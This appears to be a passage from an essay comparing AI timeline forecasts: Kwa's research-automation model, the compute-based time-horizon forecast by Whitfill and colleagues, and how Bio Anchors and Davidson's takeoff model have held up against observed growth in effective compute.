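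The forecasters also fitted a curve to the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The uplift, revenue and horizon methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is limited support for any particular form, because all three methods use the same simulation of effective compute growth and the forecasters chose the thresholds themselves. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views.

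### Kwa's model without time horizons

Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to settle the growth factor. He therefore built a model with 8 parameters in place of the AI Futures Model's 33 and left the horizon out. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f/(1 − f) = (C·S/E_half)^v

S is the efficiency of algorithms, C is compute, and their product is effective compute. L is human labor, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of all tasks doubles the labor on each of the others. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and compute, respectively. A larger β makes algorithms that are already efficient harder to improve. Doubling S reduces its growth rate from a given research effort by 19% at β = 0.3 and by half at β = 1. E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half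 the tasks.

The second equation is a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, so it never reaches full automation. It makes the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks a power law in effective compute, which means the model still assumes a form for the training requirement. Going from 50% to 99% automation raises the ratio from 1 to 99 and multiplies the requirement by 99^(1/v). Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so this factor ranges from about 1,000 to 240 million.

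Kwa chose these features to be conservative. In his model, algorithmic efficiency improves fivefold a year at the start of 2026, AI can already do 25 to 50% of the tasks, and growth in compute and labor slows after 2029. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research as today. He concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

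In his sensitivity analysis, β and 1/v had the largest effects. A β of 0.9 delayed the median to 2034. A slower rise in automation delayed it to 2036 only if 1/v exceeded 3.6. Dates after 2036 would require high values of both β and 1/v. The division of research between labor and compute made little difference, since both grow quickly in the model.

This analysis varies the numbers and keeps the logistic curve. The AI Futures Model also uses a logistic curve, but one that rises toward a ceiling of 105%, so that a system can automate all coding at a finite level of compute. If Kwa's curve had that ceiling, with the same v and the same 50% point, the increase in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 99% would fall from a factor of about 490,000 to about 3,900 at the middle of his range for 1/v. At tenfold annual growth, the ceiling alone would bring the date forward by about two years,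 which is as much as Kwa's estimate moves when β rises to 0.9.

Past data can't yet show which curve is better. Kwa notes that AI automated very little research before 2025, so there is almost no record to test the model against. METR describes the parameter values as educated guesses from other models and conversations, and the whole exercise took about 15 hours. The model is useful here mainly because it reaches an early date without superexponential horizons, so someone who rejects the argument from infinite horizons doesn't have to expect automation in the 2040s.

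### Tying the horizon to compute

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, in which slower growth in compute delays month-long tasks at 80% reliability by seven years, uses a power law that they derive instead of choosing. They start with four assumptions:

- The time horizon depends only on effective training compute, A·C, through some smooth function.
- Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^(1−β)·E^λ, where E is the compute spent on experiments. Researchers' labor, whether human or AI, is not a bottleneck.
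- Training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute.
- From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and research compute grew at constant rates.

If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Better algorithms then contribute a fixed multiple of what compute contributes to the growth of effective compute. Since the horizon also grew at a constant rate, it must have followed a power law in effective compute, meaning that each 1% increase in effective compute lengthened it by the same percentage. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

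The derivation's causal claim depends on the first assumption, because if both quantities grow exponentially for unrelated reasons, they will also look proportional. The same problem affects older technologies. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted falling costs only slightly better than time did. Production had usually grown exponentially, so the two predictors were hard to tell apart. They give different forecasts only when the input's growth rate changes.

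Whitfill and colleagues studied two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after a correction for inefficient splits between parameters and data. In the corrected data, ten times more compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold at fixed algorithms, so a horizon ten times longer needs about 160 times as much compute.

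The trend seemed to flatten at the top, so they also fitted a curve with diminishing returns, which explained 97% of the variation. On that curve, which fits only slightly better, the slowdown in compute delays week-long tasks at 50% reliability by seven years instead of two. Two families are too few to choose between the curves, and the authors treat the result as a robustness check. Adding human researchers to the model matters less, since halving the growth of compute then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

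Time horizons have since grown much faster than the forecast assumed. In OpenAI's data up to 2025, horizons and research compute grew at nearly the same rate. METR's latest estimate is that horizons double every 3.6 months, so research compute would have to grow about tenfold a year to keep up. Epoch AI's estimate for the growth of OpenAI's total compute stock in September 2025 was 2.2-fold a year. The two growth rates therefore probably no longer have a constant relation, perhaps because developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, which the formula doesn't distinguish from other training.

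The seven-year delay may largely disappear as a result. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, the 50% horizon will reach a month of work around September 2027. The 80% horizon has been about a quarter as long, so it would reach a month in the spring of 2028, roughly when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. At the old seven-month doubling rate, the 80% horizon would not get there until mid-2029, and the slowdown would matter again. The theory could still be right about longer tasks once compute growth slows, since that prediction has not yet been tested.

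### The record of Bio Anchors and Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a takeoff model that kept the training requirement from Bio Anchors but let AI speed up research on software and chips as it automated more of the tasks involved. Astral Codex Ten reports that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. (The AI Futures Project gives 2040 for Davidson's own settings.) The shift of about ten years therefore came from a change in how the supply of effective compute grows, with the form of the requirement unchanged.

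Both models underestimated the growth in effective compute. They used a rate of 3.6-fold a year for the early 2020s, but a 2025 review by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, found 10.7-fold. Crox estimated that physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, whereas the models used 1.3-fold for algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the underestimate. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither model included. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its date moved to 2030.

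The effect on Bio Anchors can be estimated by projecting training compute forward at each growth rate, from GPT-3's level of about 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020 to Cotra's median requirements. This ignores her caps on growth and the slower growth in spending she expected after 2025.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
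| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |

The error in the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by about ten years and the long-horizon date by twelve. Changing the form so that the requirement rises with the square root of the horizon would make the long-horizon date about seven years earlier at the slower growth rate and less than four years earlier at the faster one. In this calculation, the input error had a larger effect than a substantial change in form, and correcting it also reduced the effect of the form.

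The record so far provides little evidence about whether Cotra's form was right, because nobody knows the true requirement yet. The human-lifetime anchor has done worst, since effective compute passed its median in 2025 without an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI systems already do tasks that take people seconds or hours. But Cotra's horizon refers to how long feedback takes, not how long people take to do a task. At the faster growth rate, effective compute reaches that anchor's median only in 2028.

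The error in algorithmic progress also came partly from the assumed form. Applying a rate measured on AlexNet, which was an easy target by 2020, to a transformative model makes sense only if better algorithms reduce every training requirement by a similar factor. Cotra allowed for a difference between the two, but in the wrong direction.

Cotra's published distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today. One reason, according to a critique by Marius Hobbhahn that Astral Codex Ten cites, is that the model used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. Cotra spread her uncertainty about the training requirement over more than ten orders of magnitude, but included almost no uncertainty in the growth rate that converts those orders of magnitude into years.
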